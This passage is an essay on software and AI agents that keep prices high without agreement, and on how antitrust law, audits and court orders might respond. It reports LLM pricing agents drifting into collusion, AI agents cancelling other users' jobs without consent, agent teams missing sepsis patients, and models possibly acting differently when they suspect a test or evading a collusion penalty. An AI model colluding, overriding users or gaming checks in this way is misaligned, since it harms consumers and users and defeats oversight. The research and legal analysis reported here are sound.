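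The term "emergent" describes where a behaviour came from. A shopkeeper who sets software to copy every price rise across the street has given an instruction, even if the shopkeeper later forgets it. A seller who uses a chatbot to organise a cartel is misusing it. Neither case is emergent, and if the allegations about Project Nessie are true, Amazon's price rises were not emergent either, because the company planned them.

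Negligence is harder to separate from emergent behaviour, because the two can occur together. Suppose a company uses pricing software without checking how it behaves against a rival's software, and prices settle at a high level. The behaviour is emergent, but the company may still have been negligent, depending on what it could have foreseen. Companies can foresee more as researchers publish more experiments.

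Some cases fall between deliberate and unintended harm. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* gives the example of a retailer that programs its software to always undercut a rival immediately by $3. The rival cannot win customers by cutting its price, so it has less reason to cut, and both prices can end up higher. The retailer chose the rule but may never have thought about this result.

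### Programs that learned to keep prices high

The best-known simulations use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it could charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate and sometimes picks one at random to gather information. After each period it corrects the cell it has just used:

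new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much future profit counts. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, an old estimate of 100, a profit of 10 and a best next estimate of 100 give a new estimate of 100.75.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Each chose among 15 prices and saw only the two prices from the previous period, so it worked from a table of 3,375 cells. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and profits ended up 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. With four sellers, the figure was still 56 percent.

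The programs had learned to punish price cuts. When one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues also reduced δ, the weight the programs gave to future profits, so that future punishment hardly counted. The profit gain fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent, and about 12 points of that 16 could come from the limited choice of prices alone. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish, made similarly small gains.

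One objection is that the programs learn far too slowly. At a typical setting they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or roughly eight years if prices change every five minutes. A company could train its program in a simulation first, but what the program learns does not transfer well. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 percent to about 20 percent. It then returned to nearly its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

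Another objection is that the high prices may be mistakes. Economists call collusion genuine when rewards and punishments hold prices up, and spurious when the programs have failed to discover that a price cut would pay. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can lock in high prices through spurious collusion because they stop experimenting too early. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which Q-learning programs that explore enough do not collude. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes a proof that some simple programs stop colluding if they update their estimates for every price at once, not just the price they charged.

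A customer pays the same whether high prices come from punishment or from poor exploration, but the remedies differ. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2026) simulated bidding programs in online auctions and warned that too little exploration, sensible management of a limited budget, and learned punishment can look identical in outcome data. Switching to an auction in which winners pay their own bid lowered the seller's revenue with some learning programs and raised it with programs managing a budget, so a regulator who misread the cause could make things worse.

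Q-learning also seems to be rare in real pricing. Dorner objected in 2021 that such results came from markets simple enough for simple algorithms to handle, and concluded that it was too early to change the law for self-learning programs. That was a fair reading of the evidence at the time.

### Language models as sellers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, weaken the objection about slow learning because they are already trained on vast amounts of text before they enter a market. Fish and colleagues put two of them into the same kind of simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used. In each period, each model received its cost, its own recent sales and profits, both sellers' prices for up to 100 past periods, and notes it had written for itself. The instructions told it to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention cooperation or that the rival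 was also software, and the two models could communicate only through their prices.

The researchers ran the experiment on GPT-4 with two versions of the instructions, for 21 runs of 300 periods each. One version added that the model "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the competitive level, and the first led to higher prices than the second and to profits close to a monopolist's. A merchant could easily write either sentence without thinking about rivals. Asking the model would not have warned the merchant either, because when the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not.

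The sellers' pricing also showed a mild pattern of reward and punishment. Fish and colleagues estimated how each seller's price varied with its own previous price and its rival's. Their estimates imply that if a rival cut its price by $1 and kept it there, the other seller would eventually cut its own by about 20 cents under the first version and 3 cents under the second. In the two-seller example from the first section, the rival matches the whole cut. The estimates come from ordinary play, so they may miss a harsher response to a sudden deep cut. Still, they leave some doubt about whether punishment alone kept prices up.

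The August 2026 version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that models choosing how much of several products to sell divided the market between them. Fish and colleagues also cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models communicated with each other to collude. By 2026 researchers were working on ways to prevent collusion, as in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

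These markets are still artificial. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was simple and that they studied only one length of time. In a real market, costs change, new sellers enter, and a manager who sees sales fall can overrule the software.

### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, but no public record showed which stations used it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which ones did from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became available.

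Stations that adopt software may differ from those that do not, for example if they bought it because their markets were already changing. The researchers therefore used decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by individual stations, assuming that headquarters were not reacting to conditions around any one station.

According to Assad's earlier working paper, margins rose by 9 percent at stations with competitors nearby and did not rise at stations without any. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but they rose by 28 percent when both did. An increase of that size would raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to just over 10 cents. In the published article, margins in markets with two or three stations likewise rose only if all of them adopted the software.

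If the software had only predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations without competitors, so weaker competition is the more likely explanation. The study is weaker evidence on whether the harm was emergent, because its data covered prices and not the programs that set them. Harrington (2024) points out that many German stations used software from one outside developer, a2i Systems. Two competing stations may therefore have bought the same product, and its supplier could have designed in some of the restraint.

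### High prices without threats

Punishment held prices up in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, but *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that pricing programs can fail to compete even when they are unable to threaten anyone. One seller in the paper uses a "no-regret" program, which in the long run earns at least as much on average as it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. The other seller draws its price at random with fixed probabilities and ignores what its rival does, so it cannot threaten or punish.

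The two-seller example, with its hundred buyers and $6 cost, can show why prices stay high. Suppose no buyer pays more than $10. Seller B sets its price at random, charging $7 in 45 percent of periods, $8 in 25 percent and $10 in 30 percent. Seller A uses a no-regret program and sets its price in steps of ten cents. Its best options are to price just below one of B's three prices.

| Seller A's price | Share of periods in which A is cheaper | A's average profit per period |
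|---|---|---|
| $9.90 | 30% | $117 |
| $7.90 | 55% | $104.50 |
| $6.90 | 100% | $90 |

A's program settles on $9.90. It could win more often at a lower price, but it cannot predict when B's price will be low, so it would have to charge the low price in every period. B wins the other 70 percent of periods and earns $95 on average. Buyers pay $8.12 on average, although competition would have brought the price close to $6.

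The effect is larger with a finer mix of prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated that prices then reach at least about 74 percent of the monopoly price, in a model where goods cost nothing to make. They also found a version of this arrangement where neither seller could gain by switching to another algorithm. The high prices in that case are not a mistake that a cleverer owner would correct, so the distinction between genuine and spurious collusion does not cover every case.

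If both sellers used a stricter type of no-regret program, called "no-swap-regret", prices would fall to the competitive level. Researchers disagree about what to call the mixed case, though the buyers in the example pay $2.12 too much either way. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argues that it is not collusion, because "collusion is a two-way thing" and a seller must be able to avoid it by its own actions. Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the paper, observes that a seller can have regret just by being "kind of dumb", which has never been illegal.

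### Teams of agents

Harm from combinations of AI systems also occurs outside pricing. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had AI agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000. Of the 100 patients in the test group, 28 had sepsis, but the budget was enough to treat only 14 people, so a program that kept to it would miss at least half the cases.

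The researchers compared one agent with a team, both using the same model. In the team, a manager divided the work into eight parts for eight coders. On the first task, detecting sepsis, the team's program caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and 5 or less for the other two. On the second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A small gap on one task did not predict a small gap on the other.

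Team members mostly did the parts they were assigned. Teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, less often found that it missed patients, and, when they did find this, less often tried to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the gap fell to 4 points. The explanation worked less well on the news task, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

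Telling agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was making one coder responsible for the whole system's safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements first. The researchers tested only Anthropic's models, so other companies' models may behave differently.

Agents that work for different people can also achieve less together than a single coordinator would. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent, testing up to five models in 77 scenarios. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The coordinator running Claude Opus 5 completed work worth 64 percent of the best possible total, while the team reached 30 percent even though its members could exchange messages. As teams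 grew, a smaller share of the agents did anything.

A total score can hide harm to individual users. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, although some users' jobs had been cancelled or cut back.

Separate agents do not necessarily do worse than a coordinator. In a simulated clinic where urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's 84.3 percent. A coordinator is also not always desirable, because an agent that set prices for every seller in a market would be running a cartel.

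Sometimes the harm comes only from agents being alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same traffic warning kept avoiding the emptier road. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than 60 minutes, and no agent did. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the cause more precisely. Agents in groups of nine each received a number and then chose between services. The researchers used the same set of numbers twice, first giving all nine agents in a group the same number and then giving them different ones. In two models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate in both cases, but the group results differed markedly. Examining the agents one at a time would therefore have revealed almost nothing to explain the loss.

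### Rerunning the software

Researchers who study software can make the comparison that the FTC lacked in the plywood case. They can reset a program to an earlier point, change one thing, compare the results, and repeat this thousands of times.

Fish and colleagues tested why their language models kept prices high. Some of the models' notes warned against starting a price war. The researchers reset the runs to points early in the game, replaced a seller's notes with one of three such warnings, and let it set its next price. Over 3,024 reruns, prices rose by about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup. Replacing the notes also erased the seller's earlier ones, which could have affected prices by itself. But when the researchers used sentences about undercutting the rival instead, prices fell by a similar amount, so the content of the notes mattered. The effect is small compared with how far prices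 were above the competitive level, so the warnings can explain only part of the high prices.

AI systems may not behave the same way twice, so a rerun needs a control. Paliskara and colleagues had agents place group orders for several people, and the agents often ignored one person's request. When the researchers reran, without changes, the Opus 5 runs in which this had happened, the agents honoured the request in 45.5 percent of them. Blocking the agents from ordering until they had read their messages raised this to 73.1 percent, so the block accounts for about 28 points. Letting only one lead agent place the order gave 47.4 percent, about 2 points more than rerunning without changes. The judges in the plywood case had to weigh theories like these by their plausibility.

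Someone must still choose what to compare the system with. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a team of agents with a single agent, but a hospital might reasonably compare the team with its present staff. A rerun also cannot always show whose software is responsible. If the petrol figures reflect the software's effect, removing either program from a market with two stations would remove the whole 28 percent. Each station could then say that its own software did no harm alone.

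### The laboratory and the market

A rerun measures an effect inside a simulation. To do the same for a real market, an investigator would need the version of every important seller's software that ran at the time, and a model of how customers respond to prices. The customer model could be disputed as much as the economists' testimony in the Ethyl case. Tests of large teams also take a lot of computation. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that running 74 of their scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes.

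Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test, and a harmful model that behaves better at those times would look safe. A pricing experiment could understate or overstate the harm, since a model that recognises a textbook market might copy the textbook's strategy. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that published papers and antitrust cases in the training data influence how models set prices.

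Experiments like Fish and colleagues' also depend on notes that people can read and replace. Several papers they cite warn against taking a model's stated reasons at face value, so they checked whether changing the notes changed the prices. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses 25 interviews with experts to examine how advanced systems may become harder to audit before release and to investigate after an incident.

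An investigator could give a model fewer clues by replaying records of real sales. But the records show only how customers and rivals responded to the prices sellers charged, so the investigator would still have to estimate how they would have responded to lower ones.

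## Applying the old tests to software that sets prices

Suppose two shops in the same town sell similar goods that cost them $5 a unit. When their prices are equal, each sells 50 units a day. If one shop charges more than the other, it loses ten sales a day to the other for each extra dollar. Both charge $10. Neither could earn more by changing its price while the other's stayed the same, so $10 is the competitive price here.

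Each shop then trains its own pricing agent on its own sales and both shops' past prices, and instructs it to maximise profit. The shops never communicate, and neither knows what software the other uses. Some months later both charge $12. Each earns $350 a day instead of $250, and their customers together pay $200 a day more.

If one shop cut its price to $11, it would earn $360 that day. But if the other agent matched the cut the next day, each shop would earn only $300. Agents that have learned this pattern keep the price at $12, although nobody at either shop chose that price. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) starts from nearly the same story, in which two managers see their profits rise and each decides to keep the software.

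### What a regulator could prove

The judges in the plywood case wanted proof that the freight formula had affected prices. A regulator investigating the two shops could come closer to that than the FTC did. It could run copies of both agents against each other in a simulated market, then retrain them with each rival's prices hidden. If the price settled at $12 the first time and $10 the second, the regulator would have the kind of evidence that the FTC lacked.

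The shops would argue that a simulation does not match conditions in their town, and that costs or demand rose in the same months. Invoices can settle the question of costs. Demand is harder to check, but the regulator could see whether similar shops without such agents also raised their prices. The regulator would probably win this point if the shops had kept the versions of the software they were using. That might not be enough, because the plywood judges left open whether a proven effect makes parallel conduct unlawful, and the Ethyl judges also wanted a sign of oppressiveness.

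The regulator would have a harder time proving an anticompetitive purpose. The managers told their agents to maximise profit, which is what every shop tries to do, and no document mentions the other shop. The regulator's best argument is about what the managers did later. Schwartz (2026) argues in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms* that managers who notice the coordination and leave it in place do have an anticompetitive intent, but that there will be little or no evidence of it. Even with evidence, the argument could be disputed, because Du Pont and Ethyl also knew that their prices were high.

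The regulator might strengthen its case by sending both shops the results of its simulation. A manager who then changed nothing could no longer claim ignorance, but a court might still distinguish knowing about an effect from aiming at it.

The remaining sign of oppressiveness is the lack of a legitimate business reason. The shops have two, because the software saves labour and follows changes in demand. If the question is why they use pricing software, the regulator loses, as the FTC did when it conceded that Ethyl's contract clauses had a legitimate purpose.

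A regulator has a better chance if it can challenge only the software's punishment of a rival's price cuts. An agent can follow demand without punishing them, and neither shop has a reason for the punishment, since neither knew about it. The Ethyl judges said that the FTC's argument might have some merit against a company with no reason for its practice. But the shops would reply that they chose a program without choosing the punishment, and that the program needs the rival's prices to estimate demand. It does need them in this market, because ten customers switch shops for every dollar of difference in price.

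### Whether two programs can make an agreement

The Ethyl standard applies only where there is no tacit agreement, so a regulator that proved such an agreement would not need to show a sign of oppressiveness. Harrington thinks the shops have made no agreement. He defines collusion as a strategy that rewards rivals for keeping prices high and punishes them for cutting prices. He observes that US courts have outlawed the communication by which firms arrive at collusion, but not high prices or collusion in this sense.

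A judge cannot see a manager's strategy, and cannot tell from prices alone whether a firm followed a rival's increase in order to collude or because its own costs had risen too.

The two agents exchange nothing but prices, so the usual evidence of an agreement is missing. The managers had no shared understanding, because neither foresaw the result. Harrington doubts that the agents had one either, and relies on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. If programs also follow rules without understanding, they cannot have a meeting of minds.

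Philosophers still dispute Searle's argument, but Harrington's requires only that judges be unwilling to find that two programs understood each other, which seems very likely. The Justice Department took a similar view of the managers in 2017, writing that firms that independently adopt the same pricing algorithm are unlikely to be liable.

In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) accepts much of this economics but reaches the opposite conclusion. Turner and Posner disagreed about almost everything in oligopoly law, but both thought firms that knowingly follow each other's prices are, in plain language, acting together. On Sethi's reading, courts tolerate this because they cannot reliably prove it from prices, and cannot forbid it without setting prices themselves or stopping firms from displaying them.

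Sethi argues that neither reason applies to software, because an expert can test a program and a judge can order a shop to replace it. On this view, using a collusive program is the additional act that turns lawful tacit collusion into an unlawful tacit agreement, whatever the shop intended.

Sethi's closest precedent is a case against the airlines in the early 1990s. The airlines entered future fares in a shared database and delayed an increase if rivals did not match it. They never made an express agreement, but in 1994 the government obtained a consent decree that stopped most of these advance announcements. The precedent is weaker than it looks because the decree was a settlement and airline employees had deliberately used the announcements to signal rivals.

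The most doubtful step is the account of why courts tolerate tacit collusion. Sethi quotes a 2004 appeals court decision about flat glass that gives two reasons: judges have no remedy, and interdependent pricing is not an "agreement" in the statute's sense. Better tests and remedies would address only the first reason.

Section 1 also has harsher consequences than Section 5, including private suits for triple damages and criminal prosecution. Sethi counts the private suits as an advantage, since private plaintiffs brought most of the early cases about pricing algorithms. But the two shops would owe damages for an agreement that neither knew it had made. Sethi replies that firms already answer for what their employees do, and that liability would give them a reason to test their software. This is a good argument for some kind of liability, but it does not show that there was an agreement,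 because an employee who fixes prices has agreed with somebody.

### The suits over shared software

Courts have begun to rule on pricing software, but mainly in cases where competitors buy it from the same supplier. RealPage sells landlords a program that recommends rents. In December 2023 a federal court in Tennessee refused to dismiss a group of private suits against the company and its clients. The court relied largely on allegations that landlords who signed up began to put higher rents ahead of filling their apartments. A landlord acting alone would normally want to fill them, so it treated the alleged change as a sign of an agreement.

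The Justice Department also sued RealPage and settled in November 2025. The main terms restrict the software's use of competitors' nonpublic data.

In Gibson v. Cendyn, the plaintiffs sued over software that recommended prices to competing hotels. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in August 2025, and in 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Sethi reads the ruling as holding that competitors who subscribe to the same service engage only in conscious parallelism.

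These cases do not settle what happens to the two shops. The plaintiffs alleged agreements between competitors linked by a common supplier, but the shops have no common supplier and share no data. If the tenants eventually win, they will have shown that firms can collude through a shared service, which has little bearing on firms that built their own. Gibson is more relevant and helps the shops, because if subscribing to the same service is not an agreement, training separate agents can hardly be one.

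Harrington has since proposed a test for coordination through shared software, and Sethi adopts it. It is based on how the average price charged by a supplier's clients varies with the share of the market that uses the supplier, after allowing for costs and other influences. The price should rise with that share if the supplier coordinates its clients, and should not depend on it if the supplier advises each client separately. The test does not work for the two shops, because they do not share any software.

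Applying the terms of the RealPage settlement to other cases would not help the shops' customers either. Harrington argues that the harm comes from a "shared objective, not shared data". Without using anyone else's private figures, a supplier could raise every client's recommended price slightly, check each client's own profits, and continue until profits stopped rising. The shops' agents reached $12 with even less information, since each worked for one shop and saw only public prices and that shop's sales.

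### Section 5 without an agreement

Mazumdar (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Reviving Section 5 of the FTC Act*, proposes an approach that would not require the FTC to prove an agreement. The FTC already uses Section 5 against invitations to collude, in which one firm proposes a price and there is no proof that the other accepted. Mazumdar would treat a pricing algorithm as a public announcement, since programs can learn to signal planned prices to each other. The FTC would check whether the market's structure favours collusion and then look for plus factors like those courts use under Section 1. If it found both, it could argue that the algorithm was an invitation to collude. In light of the new technology, Mazumdar thinks courts should revisit the decisions that narrowed Section 5.

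Schwartz objects that until they do so, the FTC will still need to show anticompetitive intent or effect. He also finds it far-fetched to call it an announcement when a small seller turns on a pricing tool that Amazon or Walmart provides.

The two shops are also a hard case because their programs are private and only their prices are public. If a price alone can be an invitation, so can every price rise in a small market, including the price leadership that the Ethyl judges protected. Looking for plus factors brings back much of the proof that Section 5 was supposed to make unnecessary.

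Harrington would also rely on Section 5, but to ban certain pricing rules outright. In his example, two sellers can each charge a high or a low price. Each earns 4 if both prices are high and 2 if both are low. If only one seller charges the low price, it earns 6 and the other earns 1. A program that always charges the high price would be lawful, because it gives its rival no reason to charge the high price too. It would be unlawful if it charged the high price only after its rival had done so, because that punishes a price cut. An investigator would look for such rules by reading the code or, for programs too complicated to read, by feeding in different rival prices and recording the response.

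Real programs are harder to classify, and Harrington proposes a research programme rather than a ban on every program that uses rivals' past prices. Researchers would simulate many markets and look for properties that programs have when prices end up high but not when prices stay competitive. They would then ban those properties in the simulation and see whether prices fell.

Harrington judges a proposed ban by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of collusive programs it catches divided by the share of competitive programs it catches. Suppose a ban catches 80 percent of collusive programs and 4 percent of competitive ones, for a ratio of 20. Even with this high ratio, if only 20 programs in 1,000 are collusive, the ban catches 16 collusive programs and 39 competitive ones. Regulators would do better to test programs only in markets where prices already look suspicious.

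A ban of this kind addresses the Ethyl judges' complaint about fair warning better than the other proposals do, because a shop could run the published test itself or have the software run it regularly. The ban would still conflict with the Ethyl standard, which depends on purposes and reasons, unless the FTC could persuade a court that there is never a legitimate reason for a program to punish price cuts.

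Harrington thinks the properties that help firms collude are quite distinct from those that make pricing efficient. He calls this a first cut and says it needs rigorous study before anyone can draw conclusions. Sethi relies on the same claim but describes the two as "entirely separate", which is more than Harrington's paper supports.

### Sellers that follow and sellers that lead

The two agents in the example are about equally capable, but Schwartz is more worried about unequal pairs. Suppose the second shop replaces its agent with a simple tool that copies the first shop's price. The first shop now sells 50 units a day at any price customers will accept, so its profit rises with its price, from $250 at $10 to $300 at $11 and $350 at $12. Its agent learns to charge a monopoly price because the second shop no longer competes on price.

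Schwartz calls the copying program "gullible". He cites a study of Amazon in 2015 that found sellers basing their prices on competitors' prices for roughly a third of the 1,600 best-selling items.

In 2011, the pricing programs of two Amazon booksellers raised the price of a textbook about flies to $23.7 million before anybody intervened. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's, so the prices rose by about 27 percent a day. A price ceiling would have prevented such an extreme price, but as Schwartz points out, the prices would then have stayed at the ceiling, perhaps without anyone noticing.

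He concludes that antitrust law is the wrong tool because the more capable program uses lawful information and charges what earns the most, while the copying seller usually doesn't know what is happening. He proposes that Congress impose a duty of care on firms that use gullible programs, modelled on proposals to make companies liable for software that is too easy to hack. The FTC would enforce the duty without proving intent, and could act against the marketplaces that supply the tools instead of pursuing thousands of small sellers.

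This duty would not help the customers of the original two shops, because neither agent was gullible. It would also need a careful definition, because a program that follows its rival's price cuts but never its increases would look safe even though instant matching discourages price cuts.

Prices can also rise when neither program copies or punishes. Suppose the first shop changes its price once a week, while the second resets its price every hour to whatever earns it the most against the first shop's current price. The slow shop gains little from a low price because the fast one will react to it. The slow shop earns the most by charging $12.50, and the fast shop responds with $11.25. The slow shop then makes about $281 a day and the fast one about $391, compared with $250 each at the competitive price.

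Neither shop gives up any profit to keep this going, so it is not collusion even in Harrington's sense, and antitrust law has nothing to prohibit. A legislature could still limit sellers to changing prices at fixed times. That rule would be easy to check, but it would slow sellers' response to a shortage and might make collusion easier. Alternatively, the legislature could forbid programs to use rivals' prices, but someone would have to inspect the programs.

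### Ordering a program to ignore its rivals

Breyer asked in 1988 how a judge could make a firm price its goods "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". Software can ignore what it knows about rivals in a way that managers cannot. A court could order each shop to use an agent that picks the best price against the other shop's current price and gives no weight to what the other will do next. In the example, the first shop would answer $12 with $11, the second would answer $11 with $10.50, and the first would then drop to $10.25. The price would approach $10 without the judge having to name it.

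But the order would have to bind both shops. If the regulator sued only the second, the first shop's agent could learn exactly how its rival responds. The first shop would then be in the slow shop's position and could charge $12.50 while its rival charged $11.25. The average customer would pay $11.72, only 28 cents less than before the order.

One of Sethi's two suggestions for retraining a program is to limit its memory, since a program that cannot remember a rival's price cut cannot punish it. The simulations by Calvano and colleagues support this, as programs without memory made only small gains. But Sethi would still let programs respond to a rival's "current or recent prices", and the programs that learned to collude in those simulations saw only the previous period's prices. An effective rule would have to hide even those prices, and the shop would lose information it needs to estimate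 demand. Schwartz adds that hiding data from a learning program often fails because the program can reconstruct it from other data.

The other way is to reduce the program's reward in training whenever its strategy resembles collusion. Schwartz doubts that regulators could apply this fairly. A shop that raises its price to $12 may be inviting its rival to follow, or testing how many customers would stay.

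It is also hard to know what a program has learned. Sethi describes an agent that seemed to have learned to collect a coin in a video game. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still went to the coin's old location. A pricing agent might similarly learn to avoid whatever triggers the penalty and find another way to keep prices high.

Ordering a firm to change its software is therefore a real answer to Breyer's question, but a court would need a way to check the result and to keep checking it as the program continues to learn.

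### An audit based on regret

Jason Hartline, a Northwestern computer scientist, proposed an audit in 2024 with Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang that uses a seller's own records and does not require anybody to read the code. It measures regret, which is the extra profit a seller could have made by charging something else, given what its rivals actually charged. The audit uses a strict version of regret. For each price the seller used, it tests whether replacing that price every time with some other price would have earned more.

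The table shows the first shop's options on a day when the second charges $12.

| First shop's price | Units sold | Profit if a unit costs $5 | Profit if a unit costs $7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 70 | $350 | $210 |
| $11 | 60 | $360 | $240 |
| $12 | 50 | $350 | $250 |
| $13 | 40 | $320 | $240 |

At its true cost of $5, the shop would have earned $10 more a day by charging $11, so its regret is $10 a day. It didn't charge $11 because it expected the other agent to retaliate, which the measure ignores. When both shops charge $10, neither could earn more at another price, so the regret is zero. In effect, the audit checks whether a seller is obeying the order that Breyer thought impossible.

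To carry it out, the auditor needs a log from the seller. For each period the log must show how likely the program was to choose each price, which price it charged, and how many units it sold. The auditor then goes through these steps:

1. Estimate what the shop would have earned at other prices. This works only if the program sometimes tried them at random. If it charged $11 in one period out of twenty, each of those periods counts twenty times, so that together they stand in for the rest.
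2. Establish what a unit cost the shop, or the range in which the cost could plausibly lie.
3. Calculate the regret for each price that the program used.
4. Fail the seller if the regret is larger than chance could explain.

The first step can require a great deal of data. Suppose sales at $11 typically vary by ten units from one period to the next, so that profit varies by $60. The auditor would need about 150 trials at $11 to estimate the average profit to within about $5, and therefore about 3,000 periods in all. That is four months if the shop changes its price every hour and eight years if it changes its price once a day. A 2025 refinement of the audit no longer requires programs to try every price. It assumes the worst about the prices they did not try, so a seller that experiments too little may fail simply because it lacks the records to clear itself.

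A seller can pass the audit by pretending to have higher costs, as Hartline and his colleagues acknowledge. If the shop could convince the auditor that its units cost $7, $12 would be its best price and its regret would be zero. They suggest that regulators accept only costs that are reasonable for the trade. The two shops could not easily inflate their costs, because a regulator can ask their wholesaler. A company that spreads the cost of warehouses and staff over millions of products could more easily claim a higher cost per unit.

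Passing the audit also does not prove that customers are paying a competitive price. The fast shop in the earlier example always chose its best price, so it would pass while charging $11.25. The slow shop would fail, because it could have earned about $35 a day more if the fast shop's price had stayed at $11.25. Yet the slow shop had only anticipated its rival's response, which is what Turner thought any sensible seller would do. A program that sets prices badly would also fail. A failed audit is a good reason to investigate, but a regulator would still need a law that makes the seller's conduct illegal.

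## What agencies may do under old statutes today

The text of Section 5 is broad enough to cover the two shops and their $12 price, since it does not mention agreement or purpose. But the FTC lost the airline guide and Ethyl cases partly because judges doubted that Congress had meant to give it so much power. Since then, the Supreme Court has made it harder for every federal agency to find new powers in an old statute.

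### The end of deference

When the Second Circuit decided Ethyl in February 1984, courts still gave great weight to the FTC's view of what was unfair. Four months later, in an air pollution case called Chevron, the Supreme Court went further and told judges to accept an agency's reading of any ambiguous statute it enforced, as long as that reading was reasonable.

After the FTC lost three cases, it mostly returned to traditional antitrust theories, and it settled the cases that went further. In 1986 the Supreme Court said that courts owed the FTC "some deference" on what is unfair. But that case concerned dentists who had conspired to withhold X-rays from insurers, so it did not test the agency's power over harm without intent.

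The Supreme Court overruled Chevron in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo in June 2024. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that courts "must exercise their independent judgment" about whether an agency has stayed within its authority. An agency's reading of a statute can still persuade a judge, but a judge no longer has to accept it merely because it is reasonable.

After Loper Bright, Congress can still leave a decision to an agency, and Roberts gave "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples of words that allow some flexibility. The FTC can argue that "unfair" is another, because the Senate committee deliberately left it undefined in 1914, though judges would still decide how far the flexibility goes. The ruling concerned only questions of law, so courts must still accept the Commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The FTC could therefore still win a case like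 the plywood one with better evidence, but it would now get less deference in a case like the one against the airline guide, where the dispute was about the law.

Under the Supreme Court's major-questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear permission from Congress to exercise a new power of great economic or political importance. In the leading case, West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a little-used provision of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court was suspicious because the agency had found such a large power in an old provision and because Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme. A nationwide FTC rule on pricing software would invite the same suspicion.

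### The ban on non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause stops employees from joining or starting a rival business after they leave. In April 2024 the FTC issued a rule that declared nearly all such clauses unfair methods of competition. The agency estimated that they bound about 30 million American workers, or one in five, and that a ban would raise wages by at least $400 billion over ten years. The rule was based on total harm across the economy, regardless of employers' reasons for using the clauses, so it closely parallels a rule against unintended harm.

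The FTC relied on Section 6(g) of the FTC Act, which lets it "make rules and regulations" to carry out the statute. In a 1973 case about octane labels on gasoline pumps, an appeals court in Washington had accepted that this power covered binding rules. Two years later Congress set out a detailed procedure for rules on unfair or deceptive practices. It said it was not changing whatever power the agency had to make rules on unfair methods of competition, but did not say what that power was.

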